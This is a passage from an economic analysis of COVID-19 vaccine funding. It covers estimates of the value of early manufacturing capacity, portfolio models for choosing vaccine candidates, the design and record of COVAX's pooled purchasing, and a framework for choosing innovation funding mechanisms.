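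Their central case was capacity for 3 billion courses a year, half of it running from January 2021 and the rest from April. Vaccinating 70% of the world takes about 5.4 billion courses. At full speed that would last 21.5 months, and the slow start adds another 1.5. Their results for other levels of capacity follow the same rule:

months to vaccinate 70% of the world = 64.5 / C + 1.5

where C is capacity in billions of courses a year. High-income countries had signed a disproportionate share of the contracts, so they would finish in about half the time.

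Harm falls as coverage rises, but not evenly. Countries vaccinate elderly people and health workers first, so Castillo and colleagues assumed that reaching the first quarter of the population would remove 40–60% of a country's harm. At 70% coverage they assumed that all of it would end. The total benefit adds up the harm prevented over 24 months:

B = ∫₀²⁴ Σ hᵢ fᵢ(λᵢ(t)) dt

Here hᵢ is the monthly harm in a group of countries with similar incomes, λᵢ(t) is the share of its people vaccinated by month t, and fᵢ is the fraction of harm that this coverage prevents.

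In the model, the two years would have cost $24 trillion with no vaccine. Capacity for 3 billion courses a year prevented $17.4 trillion of that, or about $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. The figure of $6,200 that is also cited comes from the same model, but assumes that all the capacity was running from January.

| Capacity (billion courses a year) | Total benefit ($ trillion) | Added by the last billion ($ trillion) | Months to 70% in high-income countries | Months to 70% worldwide |
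|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Each extra billion is worth roughly half as much as the one before. Doubling capacity halves the waiting time, but doubling it again saves only half as many months. The later courses also go to people at lower risk.

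### The gap between value and price

Buyers paid $6 to $40 per course, so the average value of $5,800 was at least 145 times the price. That average includes the very valuable first billion courses, which the world was going to get anyway. For a buyer deciding whether to expand capacity, the value of the next billion courses is a better guide. The fifth billion was worth about $900 per course, still more than 20 times the highest price.

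The $17.4 trillion is also measured against having no vaccines for two years, so it doesn't isolate the effect of early payment. Athey and colleagues later used the model to estimate the effect of building at risk. If 3 billion courses of capacity had all started three months later, the benefit would have fallen from $18.8 trillion to $15.8 trillion, which makes early building worth $3 trillion, or $1,000 per course. Doubling the early capacity to 6 billion courses would have added $2.6 trillion, or about $870 per extra course.

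Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists behind the estimates, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* that advance commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses. But nobody knows how much of the capacity firms would have built without the contracts.

Firms could expect to capture little of this value. Ahuja and colleagues calculated that the same increase in capacity would bring them about $30 billion in revenue at $15 a dose, and less in profit.

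### Whether another billion courses was worth buying in 2021

By early 2021, any new vaccine capacity would arrive late. Castillo and colleagues estimated that capacity for another billion courses a year, on top of the 3 billion, would prevent $989 billion of harm if it started in April, but only $576 billion if it started in July. They also estimated that it would let the world reach 70% vaccination more than four months sooner.

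They argued that extra capacity was worth having as insurance against production faults, resistant strains or a need for boosters, even if it would probably not be needed. If the capacity to make one course a year costs $40, the top of the price range, capacity for another billion courses a year costs $40 billion. For a July start, the estimated benefit is $576 billion, so buying the capacity is worthwhile if the chance of getting that benefit is above 7% (40/576). For an April start, the threshold is 4%.

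| Capacity already in place (billion courses a year) | Start of the extra billion | Benefit ($ billion) | Break-even chance at $40 a course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | April | 1,940 | 2% |
| 2 | July | 1,273 | 3% |
| 3 | April | 989 | 4% |
| 3 | July | 576 | 7% |
| 4 | April | 540 | 7% |
| 4 | July | 257 | 16% |

The $40 is a rough stand-in for cost. Ahuja and colleagues estimated from AstraZeneca's American contract that each course of yearly capacity cost about $6, and they used $10 as their standard assumption. At $10, the break-even chance for the central case falls below 2%. But a rushed expansion might have cost far more than any contract signed in 2020. At $200 a course, the break-even chance would be 20% for April and 35% for July.

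### Choosing vaccines before anyone knows which will work

In 2020 the decision was harder because a government had to pay for capacity without knowing which vaccines would succeed. Ahuja and colleagues built a model to choose which vaccine candidates to include in a portfolio and how much capacity to fund for each.

In the model, a candidate succeeds only if it avoids problems at four levels. The August 2020 estimates included a 10% chance that no COVID-19 vaccine would work. Each established type of vaccine technology had a 20% chance of failing, compared with 40% for the new mRNA vaccines and 60% for DNA vaccines. Each narrower variety within a type had a 20% chance of failing. Finally, the individual vaccine could itself fail, with a 50% chance if it was in final-stage trials and an 86% chance if it had not yet been tested in people.

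A vaccine made from killed virus and already in final trials therefore had a chance of success of

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8%

An mRNA vaccine at the same stage had a 21.6% chance of success, which meant passing the trials and quickly reaching large-scale production.

Because candidates share some of these risks, their results are correlated. Two killed-virus vaccines in final trials would give a 43.2% chance of at least one success. Replacing one with an equally promising vaccine that uses a harmless virus as a carrier would raise this to 48.4%, because a flaw in one technology would no longer make both fail. The best third choice would be an mRNA vaccine, even though another killed-virus vaccine would have a better chance on its own. Five well-chosen candidates would give a 70.8% chance of at least one success and 15 would give 85.8%, but no number of candidates could raise the chance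 above 90%.

The model then added capacity, candidate by candidate, until the cost of adding more exceeded the expected savings. For the United States, the result was 27 candidates with capacity for 462 million courses a month, more than one for every American. Only 98 million of those monthly courses were expected to come from vaccines that worked. The cost was $170 per person and the expected benefit was $923. Poorer countries, with less output to protect, would fund fewer candidates: 12 in Chile and between one and two in the average low-income country.

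The cost to the United States comes to about $55 billion. Athey and colleagues estimate that Operation Warp Speed spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates, a broader count than GAO's $12.8 billion. Ahuja and colleagues had urged high-income countries to invest at least $100 billion in total, but met "sticker shock" everywhere they went.

The second half of the American budget would have been worth much less than the first. The first half would have produced $775 of benefit per person for $85, or about nine dollars for each dollar spent. The second half would have added $148 for another $85, or about $1.75 per dollar. In the model, the case for spending about $28 billion, 50% more than Operation Warp Speed, is very strong, and the case for spending $55 billion is moderate. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that they count a dollar of public money as costing only a dollar, although taxes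 also distort the economy. That omission matters little for the first half of the budget and more for the second.

### Recommended, actual and zero early investment

Ahuja and colleagues then compared their recommendation with what governments did, and with a world in which nobody built capacity before approval.

| Early investment | Capacity of approved vaccines (billion courses a year) | Benefit over no early investment ($ billion) | 70% vaccinated by |
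|---|---|---|---|
| United States, recommended | 1.05 | 557 | March 2021 |
| United States, actual | 0.45 | 390 | July 2021 |
| United States, none | – | – | October 2021 |
| World, recommended | 7.12 | 2,749 | October 2021 |
| World, actual | 3.75 | 1,606 | June 2022 |
| World, none | – | – | September 2022 |

By this estimate, following the recommendation would have been worth $167 billion more to the United States than what it actually did, and $1.14 trillion more to the world. Athey and colleagues later put the world's gain at $1.7 trillion, using a lower figure for actual capacity.

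Each date comes from dividing the number of courses needed by the monthly supply. In the "actual" case, the United States receives 37.5 million courses a month from January 2021 and needs about 229 million to reach 70% of its people, which takes six months. The recommended capacity supplies 87.5 million a month and reaches the same target in less than three months. With no early investment, deliveries run at the actual rate but start three months later, in April. Three months is a short time to build factories from nothing, so the comparison probably understates what the investments of 2020 achieved.

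The recommended dates assume that every course is given as soon as it leaves the factory. Finishing by March would have meant giving about 5.8 million doses a day. American health workers averaged about 1.4 million a day between the first authorisation and 27 March 2021. Doses were scarce for much of that time, so clinics may have been able to work faster, but a fourfold increase would have needed many more staff and sites. March 2021 is better read as the date by which the United States could have had enough vaccine. Even that depends partly on AstraZeneca's vaccine, which is included in the American figures but had not been authorised in the United States by the end of 2021.

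The cost of the extra capacity must also be subtracted from these gains. For this comparison, Ahuja and colleagues assumed a price of $20 per course of yearly capacity, because worldwide demand on that scale would push prices up. At that price, the recommended portfolios cost about $73 billion for the United States and $291 billion for the world. The United States actually spent $18 billion, and Tabarrok thinks the world spent roughly $20 billion. Each additional dollar needed to reach the recommended portfolios would have returned about three dollars in the United States and four worldwide, which is a good return but far below the ratio of $5,800 to $40.

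The true return may have been higher. The calculation counts the recommended portfolio's benefits only for vaccines that succeeded anyway, leaving out any that might have succeeded with extra money. It also assumes that better treatments and other measures would have halved the pandemic's harm before vaccines arrived. Ahuja and colleagues later called this assumption too optimistic, because infections were at a record high when vaccination began.

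### Whether money could have bought more capacity

Many experts believed in 2020 that capacity could not grow any faster. If they were right, none of these benefits could have been achieved. Castillo and colleagues answered that governments should ask firms for bids to expand, to find out what was possible and at what cost. Tabarrok replied to doubts about the April date that "you can do a lot for a trillion dollars".

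Bown provides some evidence for the doubters' view. A supplier of the giant disposable bags used in vaccine production said in May 2021 that it needed 16 to 18 weeks to deliver, and that many customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months. An order placed in early 2021 with a wait that long could not have produced vaccine by July. Merck began converting its vial-filling plant in March 2021 and took seven months, so it also finished after July.

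Expanding vaccine capacity also took resources from other patients. The contractor Catalent had to break an agreement to package a drug for thyroid eye disease because a vaccine order had legal priority. The benefit estimates do not subtract such losses.

The same evidence is a much weaker argument against investing in the spring of 2020, when a ten-month wait would still have been tolerable. Governments had barely tested how far capacity could expand by then. One of the main American payments to a maker of specialised factory inputs, $32 million to Cytiva, did not come until October, and Bown thinks it was probably too small. Suppliers also had little reason to expand on their own, since demand would collapse once the pandemic ended.

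In early 2021, vaccine production was running at only 0.5 to 0.7 billion courses a year, far below the 3 billion that Castillo and colleagues assumed. But output grew quickly, and Bown estimates that by the end of the year four vaccines had supplied enough for roughly 3 billion people, not counting Chinese or Russian products. The central case of Castillo and colleagues implies about 2.6 billion courses in 2021, so it was too optimistic about the first months but not about the year as a whole.

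Ahuja and colleagues also tested what would happen if capacity was hard to expand. If raising capacity by 1% required paying 3% more, the price would settle at about $40 per course of yearly capacity. If it required paying only 0.75% more, the price would be about $10 and the world's net benefit would be about twice as large. Scarcity therefore weakens the case for early capacity, but even at $40, the United States would still fund 12 candidates in the model, twice as many as the country actually chose.

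Some of the extra supply could have come without new factories. In December 2020, Britain extended the gap between doses from four weeks to twelve so that more people could get a first dose. Tabarrok estimates that syringes that waste less vaccine could add 20% to supply. Athey and colleagues describe simulations in which half doses that were 80% as effective as full ones prevented a third more deaths, because they reached people sooner. Full doses did as well only when a half dose was no more than 40% as effective. Most governments barely tried half doses, although a trial would have cost at most tens of millions of dollars.

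### More vaccines worked than the model expected

No candidate in the model had more than a 29% chance of success, yet five of the six that Operation Warp Speed backed won American or EU authorisation. Ahuja and colleagues said this might have been luck, or their estimates might have been too low. Most of the 142 candidates in development in August 2020 never reached useful scale. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine for $1 billion, but the university abandoned it because it caused false positives on HIV tests.

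A buyer needs a wider portfolio of vaccine candidates to be reasonably sure of one success when each candidate is less likely to work. When Ahuja and colleagues halved each candidate's own chance of failing, the recommended American capacity fell by 27%, from 462 million to 337 million courses a month. Middle-income countries would have bought more, because each dollar of capacity was now more likely to yield vaccine, so the world total fell by only 8%.

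If officials knew more than the model about which candidates were likely to work, they were right to back six rather than 27. But as Athey and colleagues argue, such knowledge would have strengthened the case for building more capacity for those six. The high success rate is therefore a good objection to the number of candidates the model recommended, but it does little to undermine the recommended capacity.

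### Refusal, new variants and unused doses

Both models assume that the pandemic's harm ends when 70% of people are vaccinated. The figure comes from a standard formula for herd immunity, the level of protection at which infections start to die out:

share to vaccinate = (1 − 1/R₀) / x

R₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and x is the vaccine's effectiveness at preventing transmission. With the early estimates of 2.2 for R₀ and 75% for x, about 70% of the population must be vaccinated to reach the threshold. If R₀ rises to 4, the share is 100%, and with a vaccine that blocks transmission less well, vaccinating everyone would not be enough. More transmissible variants emerged, vaccines were less effective at stopping their spread than at preventing severe illness, and epidemiologists gave up the target.

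This reduces the value of the last courses more than that of the first, which protected the people most likely to die. Counting only lost output is a rough way to allow for this, and it halves every benefit. The break-even chance for another billion courses then rises to between 8% and 14%, which is still low enough to justify buying if the capacity could have arrived on time. Castillo and colleagues also point out that a resistant strain could make some existing capacity useless, and spare capacity for other vaccines would then be worth more.

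Vaccine refusal is a more serious problem for the worldwide estimates. By June 2022, 54% of people in lower-middle-income countries and 13% in low-income countries had completed an initial course of vaccination. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that coverage in the poorest countries seemed to be levelling off well short of 70%, so more capacity might not have sped up vaccination there much. Supply was no longer the main constraint, and Africa's first COVID-19 vaccine factory had received no orders.

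They reply that weak demand in 2022 does not show that demand was weak in 2021, when the disease seemed more threatening. Surveys found people in poorer countries more willing to be vaccinated than people in some rich ones. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, likewise concludes that supply was the major barrier in most countries. Nine months after the first approvals, coverage was below 50% worldwide and below 8% in Africa.

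That answer works well for 2021 but less well for 2022. Another billion courses of capacity would have let the world reach 70% vaccination in mid-2022 instead of late 2022, but by then many unvaccinated people were not waiting for a dose. The gain from rich countries finishing one or two months earlier, when vaccine was scarce, is more certain. It also accounts for much of the dollar value, because the model divides economic harm between countries by their output. For the poorest countries, Athey and colleagues later estimated that capacity to vaccinate 40% of their people within a year was worth $350 per course at the start of 2021, which is far below $5,800 but well above the price.

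Leftover doses are weaker evidence against the investment than they seem. A buyer who orders extra in case several vaccines fail will usually end up with too many doses, just as most people who insure a house never make a claim. A billion unused courses at $40 each would have cost $40 billion, and at $1 trillion a month, the pandemic cost the world about that much in a little over a day.

### Later assessments and the authors' own part

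The economists who made these estimates had a stake in the answer. Kremer advised the World Bank on vaccines, and he, Athey and Snyder served unpaid on a group that advised on the design of COVAX. Before Operation Warp Speed began, Athey, Kremer, Snyder and Tabarrok publicly urged the United States to spend $70 billion. When they compare recommended with actual investment, they are therefore testing their own advice with their own model. They disclosed these roles and published the portfolio model's code, so others can change the assumptions.

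Later assessments mostly agree with them, but many come from the same circle. Kominers and Tabarrok (2022), in *Vaccines and the Covid-19 pandemic*, found that spending on vaccines was still far below what the social return justified. In extracts from the paper published in Conversable Economist's *Some economics of pandemic vaccination* (2023), they argue that every country underinvested and that the United States did more than any other, and suggest that voters reward politicians for handling emergencies but not for avoiding them. Tabarrok (2024) repeats that almost every country invested too little, citing three papers he co-wrote. Bown, who was not part of the team, cites its estimate that the United States should have spent more than three times as much, but does not test it.

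Glennerster and colleagues, also drawing on the team's earlier work, expect future pandemics to cost the world about $700 billion a year on average, mostly through deaths. Athey and colleagues cite related work in which spending $60 billion in advance on factories and inputs, plus $2.2 billion a year in expected production costs, yields a net benefit of $28 billion a year. Building before an outbreak gives suppliers years to expand, which avoids input shortages like those of 2021. But the net benefit depends on how often severe pandemics occur, and the historical record contains very few.

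## COVAX and pooled purchasing for poorer countries

Most low-income countries placed no vaccine orders of their own in 2020 and expected to receive doses through COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world and share them by need. Gavi, the WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research, launched COVAX in April 2020, and 193 participants joined. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, poor countries had waited for rich ones to donate their surplus. COVAX's founders meant to avoid this by buying early, but nearly half the doses it delivered were donations.

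### How the scheme worked

Gavi ran the purchasing arm, the COVAX Facility, for two groups of countries. Self-financing countries, mostly with high or upper-middle incomes, paid for their own doses. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer economies through a fund called the COVAX AMC. According to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), the founders hoped that a single buyer acting for both groups, some 190 countries in all, would get better terms than most of them could get alone. They also hoped it could sign contracts for many vaccines, so that a country whose own choices failed would still have a supply.

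A self-financing country could make a committed purchase, which bound it to buy its doses through COVAX, or an optional purchase, which let it turn down particular vaccines. Most chose the optional kind, according to Ahuja and colleagues. This suited governments that had already ordered directly from manufacturers and wanted COVAX as insurance. Optional purchasers could order enough for up to half their people, while the initial target for donor-supported countries was 20%. Britain had pressed for this option, and many of the people Cooper and colleagues consulted thought it unfair.

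Gavi planned two kinds of guarantee for manufacturers. A volume guarantee was an advance purchase agreement under which Gavi would buy a stated number of doses once regulators and the WHO had cleared the vaccine. A market-wide guarantee would have been open to any company with a successful vaccine. Gavi signed volume guarantees with about ten companies but never set up the market-wide guarantee.

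Under rules written by the WHO, each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it could protect the most vulnerable 20%, and only then could any country receive doses for more people. Staff from Gavi and the WHO used an algorithm to divide up each batch, and an independent group reviewed the result. Supplies arrived so unpredictably that the staff ran 14 rounds of allocation, each in a different way, and few outsiders could understand how they had reached the figures.

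### How far the COVAX AMC was an advance market commitment

The market-wide guarantee would have been an AMC in the same sense as the 2009 pilot. It would have needed a large secured fund and detailed legal rules, which had taken the pilot's sponsors years to arrange. Cooper and colleagues think Gavi was right not to attempt that in an emergency. The COVAX AMC instead became a way to raise money, though the AMC name still lent the scheme credibility and helped the pilot's donors move their leftover money into it.

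| Feature | Pneumococcal pilot | COVAX AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Who could earn the money | Any supplier that met the specification and won a supply contract | Companies with which Gavi negotiated individually |
| Price | The same top-up and price cap for everyone | Different for each company, from $3 to about $6.75 a dose in 2021 |
| Funding | $1.5 billion under legal agreements before the first supply contract | Raised as the programme went along |
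| Test of the product | WHO prequalification and an independent committee | WHO emergency listing |
| What the user paid | A copayment | Nothing at first; countries could later pay for extra doses |

In both schemes, donors signed legal agreements to pay for poor countries' vaccines, and most of the money depended on an approved product. But a manufacturer outside Gavi's negotiations could not count on any payment from the COVAX AMC, however good its vaccine, so the fund gave it little reason to invest.

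Free doses also removed the pilot's market test. Countries could refuse a shipment, and some did, but by then Gavi or a donor government had usually committed to pay for it. From mid-2021 countries could buy additional doses through COVAX with their own money or development loans, and fifteen agreed to spend $800 million on 140 million doses. An interviewee in Senegal said interest was limited because it was hard to justify buying doses that a country might get for free.

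Gavi's deals with the Serum Institute of India did more to expand production than any other contract, and they were partly push funding. In two deals in the summer and early autumn of 2020, Gavi ordered 200 million doses at $3 each and paid half the price, $300 million, in advance. The company was to use the money to build capacity reserved for poorer countries, which it could use for either AstraZeneca's vaccine or Novavax's, depending on which worked. Gavi did not yet have the cash, so the Gates Foundation bore the risk.

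Elsewhere the contracts seem to have added little capacity. In interviews with the evaluators, manufacturers did not credit COVAX with changing their plans. The leading firms already had more orders from rich countries than they could fill, so another promise to buy gave them no new reason to expand. COVAX may have mattered more to later entrants such as the Chinese company Clover, for which it was one of the largest potential customers.

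### From pledges to deliveries

Gavi asked donors for $2 billion in June 2020. By December they had pledged $2.4 billion and signed agreements for nearly all of it, but had paid only $400 million, mostly because governments needed parliamentary or similar approval before they could release the money. Gavi's rules required it to have funds available before signing a binding order, and its audit and finance committee at first refused to let it bridge the gap from its ordinary budget.

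At the end of 2020 Gavi had binding contracts for 370 million doses, 200 million from the Serum Institute and 170 million from AstraZeneca. The United States had already secured rights to 800 million doses by August 2020. In January 2021 Pfizer agreed to supply COVAX, but with only 40 million doses. Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax signed in May, and three Chinese companies followed in June and July.

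Gavi blames the slow start on a shortage of cash. Some of its senior staff disagreed, telling the evaluators that no finished deal had ever waited for money. The dates partly support them, since the contracts with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson came months after donors had paid in large sums. But a buyer with money in the summer of 2020 might have started more negotiations, so the shortage may still have contributed to the delay. By the end of 2021, donors had pledged $10.1 billion and paid $8.2 billion.

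#### India's export halt

COVAX doses reached India in January 2021, and the first international shipment arrived in Ghana on 24 February. Forty-two days later, COVAX had delivered 38 million doses to 100 countries. Gavi was relying on the Serum Institute for 64% of the doses it allocated for the first five months of the year.

The Indian government halted vaccine exports in April, during a deadly second wave of infections. By October, the Serum Institute had supplied an estimated 867 million doses to India's own vaccination programme. India was one of the countries the COVAX AMC supported, so the new capacity did serve people the donors wanted to reach, but African countries that had counted on the same factory had to wait.

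Cooper and colleagues consider the reliance on the Serum Institute reasonable, because no other company was clearly willing and able to supply similar volumes so early. But the risk was foreseeable. The company's chief executive had reported that India was considering export restrictions, and UNICEF had already struggled to get protective equipment out of the country. A buyer that pays for a production line can get first claim on its output from the manufacturer, but that claim is of little use if the government blocks exports.

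#### Donations and final totals

Gavi had traditionally discouraged donated vaccines, and COVAX's founders had made no arrangements for them, but COVAX needed them after the export halt. For each donation, Gavi, the donor country and the manufacturer had to agree on terms, including who would be liable for side effects. Some doses arrived so close to expiry that countries refused them or could not use them in time.

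The largest source was an American deal for 500 million Pfizer doses, announced in June 2021 and doubled in September. The United States bought and donated some of these doses, and Gavi paid for the rest under Pfizer's agreement with the American government. Donations made up about half of COVAX's deliveries in 2021. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) gives the later totals.

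| Recipients | Goal for the end of 2021 (million doses) | Delivered by the end of 2021 (million) | Delivered by the end of 2023 (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-supported countries | 950 | 833 | Almost 1,800 |
| Self-financing countries | 950 | About 110 | More than 200 |
| All participants | 2,000 | 957 | 1,980 |

Gavi (2023) told its board that by 2 October 2023 COVAX had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries, including 1.76 billion to 87 of the donor-supported countries. COVAX bought 53% of the final total of 1.98 billion doses and received the other 47% as donations. It also planned to set aside 50 million doses for refugees and others whom government programmes did not reach, but delivered only about 2.5 million. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, and humanitarian agencies could not provide it.

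Most deliveries in 2021 came in the last months of the year, and in 2022 the shortage turned into a surplus. More than half of the supply Gavi had secured was in options, which it could decline. It also negotiated its firm orders down from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. About 9% of COVAX's doses went to waste before they reached any country, which the partners thought acceptable given how uncertain future demand had been.

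Several people told RTI International that Gavi's cuts to its orders might make manufacturers warier of a future pooled buyer. This is a version of the hold-up problem, since Gavi made the cuts after suppliers had prepared to fill the orders. Some of the cuts came before suppliers had produced the doses, which limited the damage. A future contract could avoid the problem by including more purchase options, each with an agreed fee.

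### Why rich countries bought separately

Cooper and colleagues attribute the 2021 shortfall mainly to competition from rich countries. COVAX's designers knew these countries would place their own orders, but did not expect them to buy so much so quickly. Before COVAX's design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy through it.

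Ahuja and colleagues analysed which countries would want to join a common pool and found that rich countries do better on their own if the pool divides vaccine by population. In an invented example, a rich country of 50 million people has $2 billion to spend, and a group of poorer countries with 150 million people has $400 million. Capacity to make one course a year costs $20. On its own, the rich country can buy capacity for 100 million courses a year and vaccinate its whole population in six months.

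If both sides pool their money, they can buy 120 million courses a year. The rich country has a quarter of the people, so it gets 30 million courses a year and needs 20 months. It pays five-sixths of the bill and waits more than three times as long as it would if it bought alone. Each further dollar it contributes buys its citizens only 25 cents' worth of vaccine, so even a government that stays in the pool has reason to contribute less.

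In the first half-year, the poorer countries receive 45 million courses through the pool, compared with 10 million if each side buys separately. But the last person gets a vaccine on the same date either way, provided that the rich country releases its capacity as soon as it has finished, because it takes 20 months to make 200 million courses at 120 million a year. Sharing by population therefore changes who waits, which matters most for old people and health workers in poor countries.

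Ahuja and colleagues suggest linking each country's share more closely to what it pays. In the example, strictly proportional shares would give the rich country its 100 million courses a year and remove its reason to leave. The poorer countries would get only what they could have bought alone. Both sides could still save on negotiation and spread their risk over more vaccines, but any transfer from rich to poor would have to be an open donation.

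Separate buying does less harm if the orders pay for new factories that later supply everyone. Rich countries helped fund much of the world's manufacturing capacity, but they ordered far more than they needed and were slow to release the excess.

Self-financing countries that joined COVAX sometimes took doses they hardly needed. For April to June 2021, COVAX allocated 270,000 doses to Britain, which had given a first dose to about 20% of its people by February and 60% by June. In many low-income countries, the share was still below 10% at the end of the year. But self-financing countries paid before most donors did, and their money covered most of COVAX's first order from Pfizer.

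### Speed and fairness

Poor countries usually wait years for a new vaccine. Through COVAX, the first of them received doses within about three months of the start of vaccination in rich countries, which Cooper and colleagues call historically fast. But the early shipments were small. By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered enough doses to give one to 22% of people in low-income countries, but only 9% had received one.

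Part of the gap arose because so much of the vaccine arrived late in the year. Delivery within countries was another obstacle. Gavi had expected the World Bank and others to pay for refrigeration, transport and staff, and did not approve a large budget of its own, $775 million, until June 2021. In Senegal, officials said that COVAX's doses arrived after interest in vaccination had faded. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, vaccine went to places that had refrigerators, and health workers could hardly move it from there.

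Demand could rise, though. In 2022 Gavi, the WHO and UNICEF gave extra help to 34 countries with very low coverage. The share of people in those countries with a full initial course rose from 3% in January 2022 to 28% in May 2023, though RTI International cautions that many other things affected these figures. By the end of 2023, still only 36% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose. Among older adults, 39% had received a full course in low-income countries, compared with 95% in rich countries.

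Until September 2021, COVAX's allocation rule was a source of unfairness because it ignored vaccine that countries had obtained elsewhere. A country with large orders of its own received the same priority as one that depended on COVAX. Gavi's staff said that they lacked reliable data on other supplies and had legal obligations to every participant. Many of the people the evaluators consulted doubted that poor data justified the rule, because the WHO was already publishing vaccination rates. The distribution became more equal once the staff began to favour countries with low coverage.

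#### Low prices and a place in the queue

COVAX paid an average of $5.79 a dose in 2021. For Pfizer's vaccine it paid an estimated $6.75, while rich countries paid an average of $20.85. Manufacturers often charge poor countries less, so Gavi's bargaining may explain only part of the lower price.

The low price may also have delayed COVAX's deliveries. Many of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed believed that manufacturers had served better-paying customers first, though no company admitted it. Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, so Gavi could do little about delays. Matching the rich countries' price for Pfizer's vaccine would have cost about $28 more per course. Athey and colleagues later estimated that early capacity was worth far more than that to the poorest countries, at $350 per course. But paying more would have helped only if richer buyers had not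 raised their own offers, and the evaluators doubt that COVAX could have won a bidding war.

#### Lives saved

Modellers at Imperial College London estimated for Gavi that COVID-19 vaccines had averted 13.3 million deaths in the donor-supported countries by the end of 2022, and that doses from COVAX accounted for 2.7 million of these. Like the pneumococcal figure of 700,000, the 2.7 million measures the effect of the doses, not of the purchasing scheme. Without COVAX, some donors would have sent their surplus directly, and some countries would have bought more for themselves. But COVAX supplied 74% of the doses that low-income countries received, and it is hard to see who else would have replaced most of them in 2021 and 2022.

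RTI International also cites estimates of how many more lives a fairer distribution would have saved. Wells and Galvani estimated that 156,900 more people would have lived if every country had received enough vaccine for 20% of its population before any country got more, and 599,300 if the threshold had been 40%. Moore and colleagues estimated that full sharing would have saved 1.3 million more lives by the end of 2021.

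#### Gavi's defence

Critics wanted COVAX to name the governments that hoarded vaccine and to press companies to share their technology. Gavi's staff answered that confidentiality clauses prevented them from discussing contracts, and that public criticism would not have moved politicians under pressure to vaccinate their own voters first. They also defended having a small group design the scheme with little input from poorer countries, saying that wider consultation would have taken too long. The evaluators accept the need for speed but think relying on so small a group contributed to the over-optimistic assumptions about rich countries and manufacturers.

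In its formal response, Gavi called the first evaluation "an important and generally balanced critique". Gavi commissioned both evaluations, the second with its partners, and some evaluators worked on both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be. The evaluations are still more credible than Gavi's publicity because they record disputes among its staff.

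### Money for the next outbreak

Usher (2023), in *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines*, reported in July of that year that COVAX had $2.7 billion left unspent as it wound down. Gavi intended to keep about 60% of it for more COVID-19 vaccine, although demand was close to zero and donations covered 80% of that year's deliveries. Much of the surplus came from the Pandemic Vaccine Pool, a reserve donors had set up in 2022 in case a dangerous new variant appeared.

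Gavi's board has since approved an initial $290 million from the savings to vaccinate children who had missed routine doses during the pandemic, according to Gavi (2023). DevelopmentAid, a website for the aid sector, reported that Gavi also planned to use the savings for a First Response Fund and an African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator.

The First Response Fund is meant to close the gap between pledges and cash that Gavi faced in 2020. Gavi's *The Vaccine Alliance in 2023* gives the fund's size as $500 million and describes it as part of a Day Zero Financing Facility for pandemics. That is slightly more than donors had paid into the COVAX AMC by December 2020, and Gavi would have the money at the start of a pandemic. At COVAX's average price, it would buy about 86 million doses. That is enough to sign early contracts or contain a limited outbreak, but in a global pandemic Gavi would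 soon have to raise far more while rich countries were placing their own orders.

The manufacturing accelerator responds to the dependence on distant suppliers that India's export halt exposed. Delays at COVAX had already led African governments to buy through their own scheme, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust. More factories in Africa would give such buyers another source of supply, but would not remove the risk of an export ban. A government with a vaccine factory and an epidemic at home would face the same pressure India did, so a buyer would still need suppliers in several countries.

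## When a result can be specified well enough to pay for

Buyers of COVID-19 vaccines disputed prices, quantities and dates, but they rarely argued about what counted as a working vaccine, because regulators and the WHO decided that using methods established before the pandemic. Many other results a funder might want have no such test. For example, a better understanding of ageing would be very valuable, but no court could determine whether a supplier had delivered it.

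Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, propose a way to choose among 15 funding tools that starts from what the funder can write into a contract. They wrote it for American agencies, which spend about $150 billion a year on research and development and may reuse whatever tool they already know. Their framework rules out pull funding for many problems, even though one co-author, Christopher Snyder, helped design the pneumococcal commitment and another works for the Market Shaping Accelerator, a group that designs pull funding.

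### Three questions for the funder

Under the framework, the funder considers whether it can define the problem, specify a verifiable solution, and identify capable performers (the people or firms who would do the work) before they start. The funder does not need to know the performers personally, as long as an auction, a call for proposals or an expert panel can reliably separate strong candidates from weak ones.

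| Can the funder define the problem? | Specify a solution? | Identify capable performers? | Tools that make the most of what the funder knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | No | Field building, tax credits for research |
| No | – | Yes | Grants to a researcher for a broad agenda, in-house science |
| Yes | No | No | Relative prize |
| Yes | No | Yes | Research contract, joint venture, coordinated research programme |
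| Yes | Yes | No | Absolute prize, milestone payments, AMC, subsidy per unit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Procurement contract, project grant, loan |

Field building means training people and creating shared resources for a young discipline. In a coordinated research programme, such as those run by the American defence research agency DARPA, managers steer a set of projects towards a goal. A funder that can answer yes to all three questions can still use either of these tools, or any of the other 13, but Clancy and colleagues presume that it does better with one that uses its extra knowledge.

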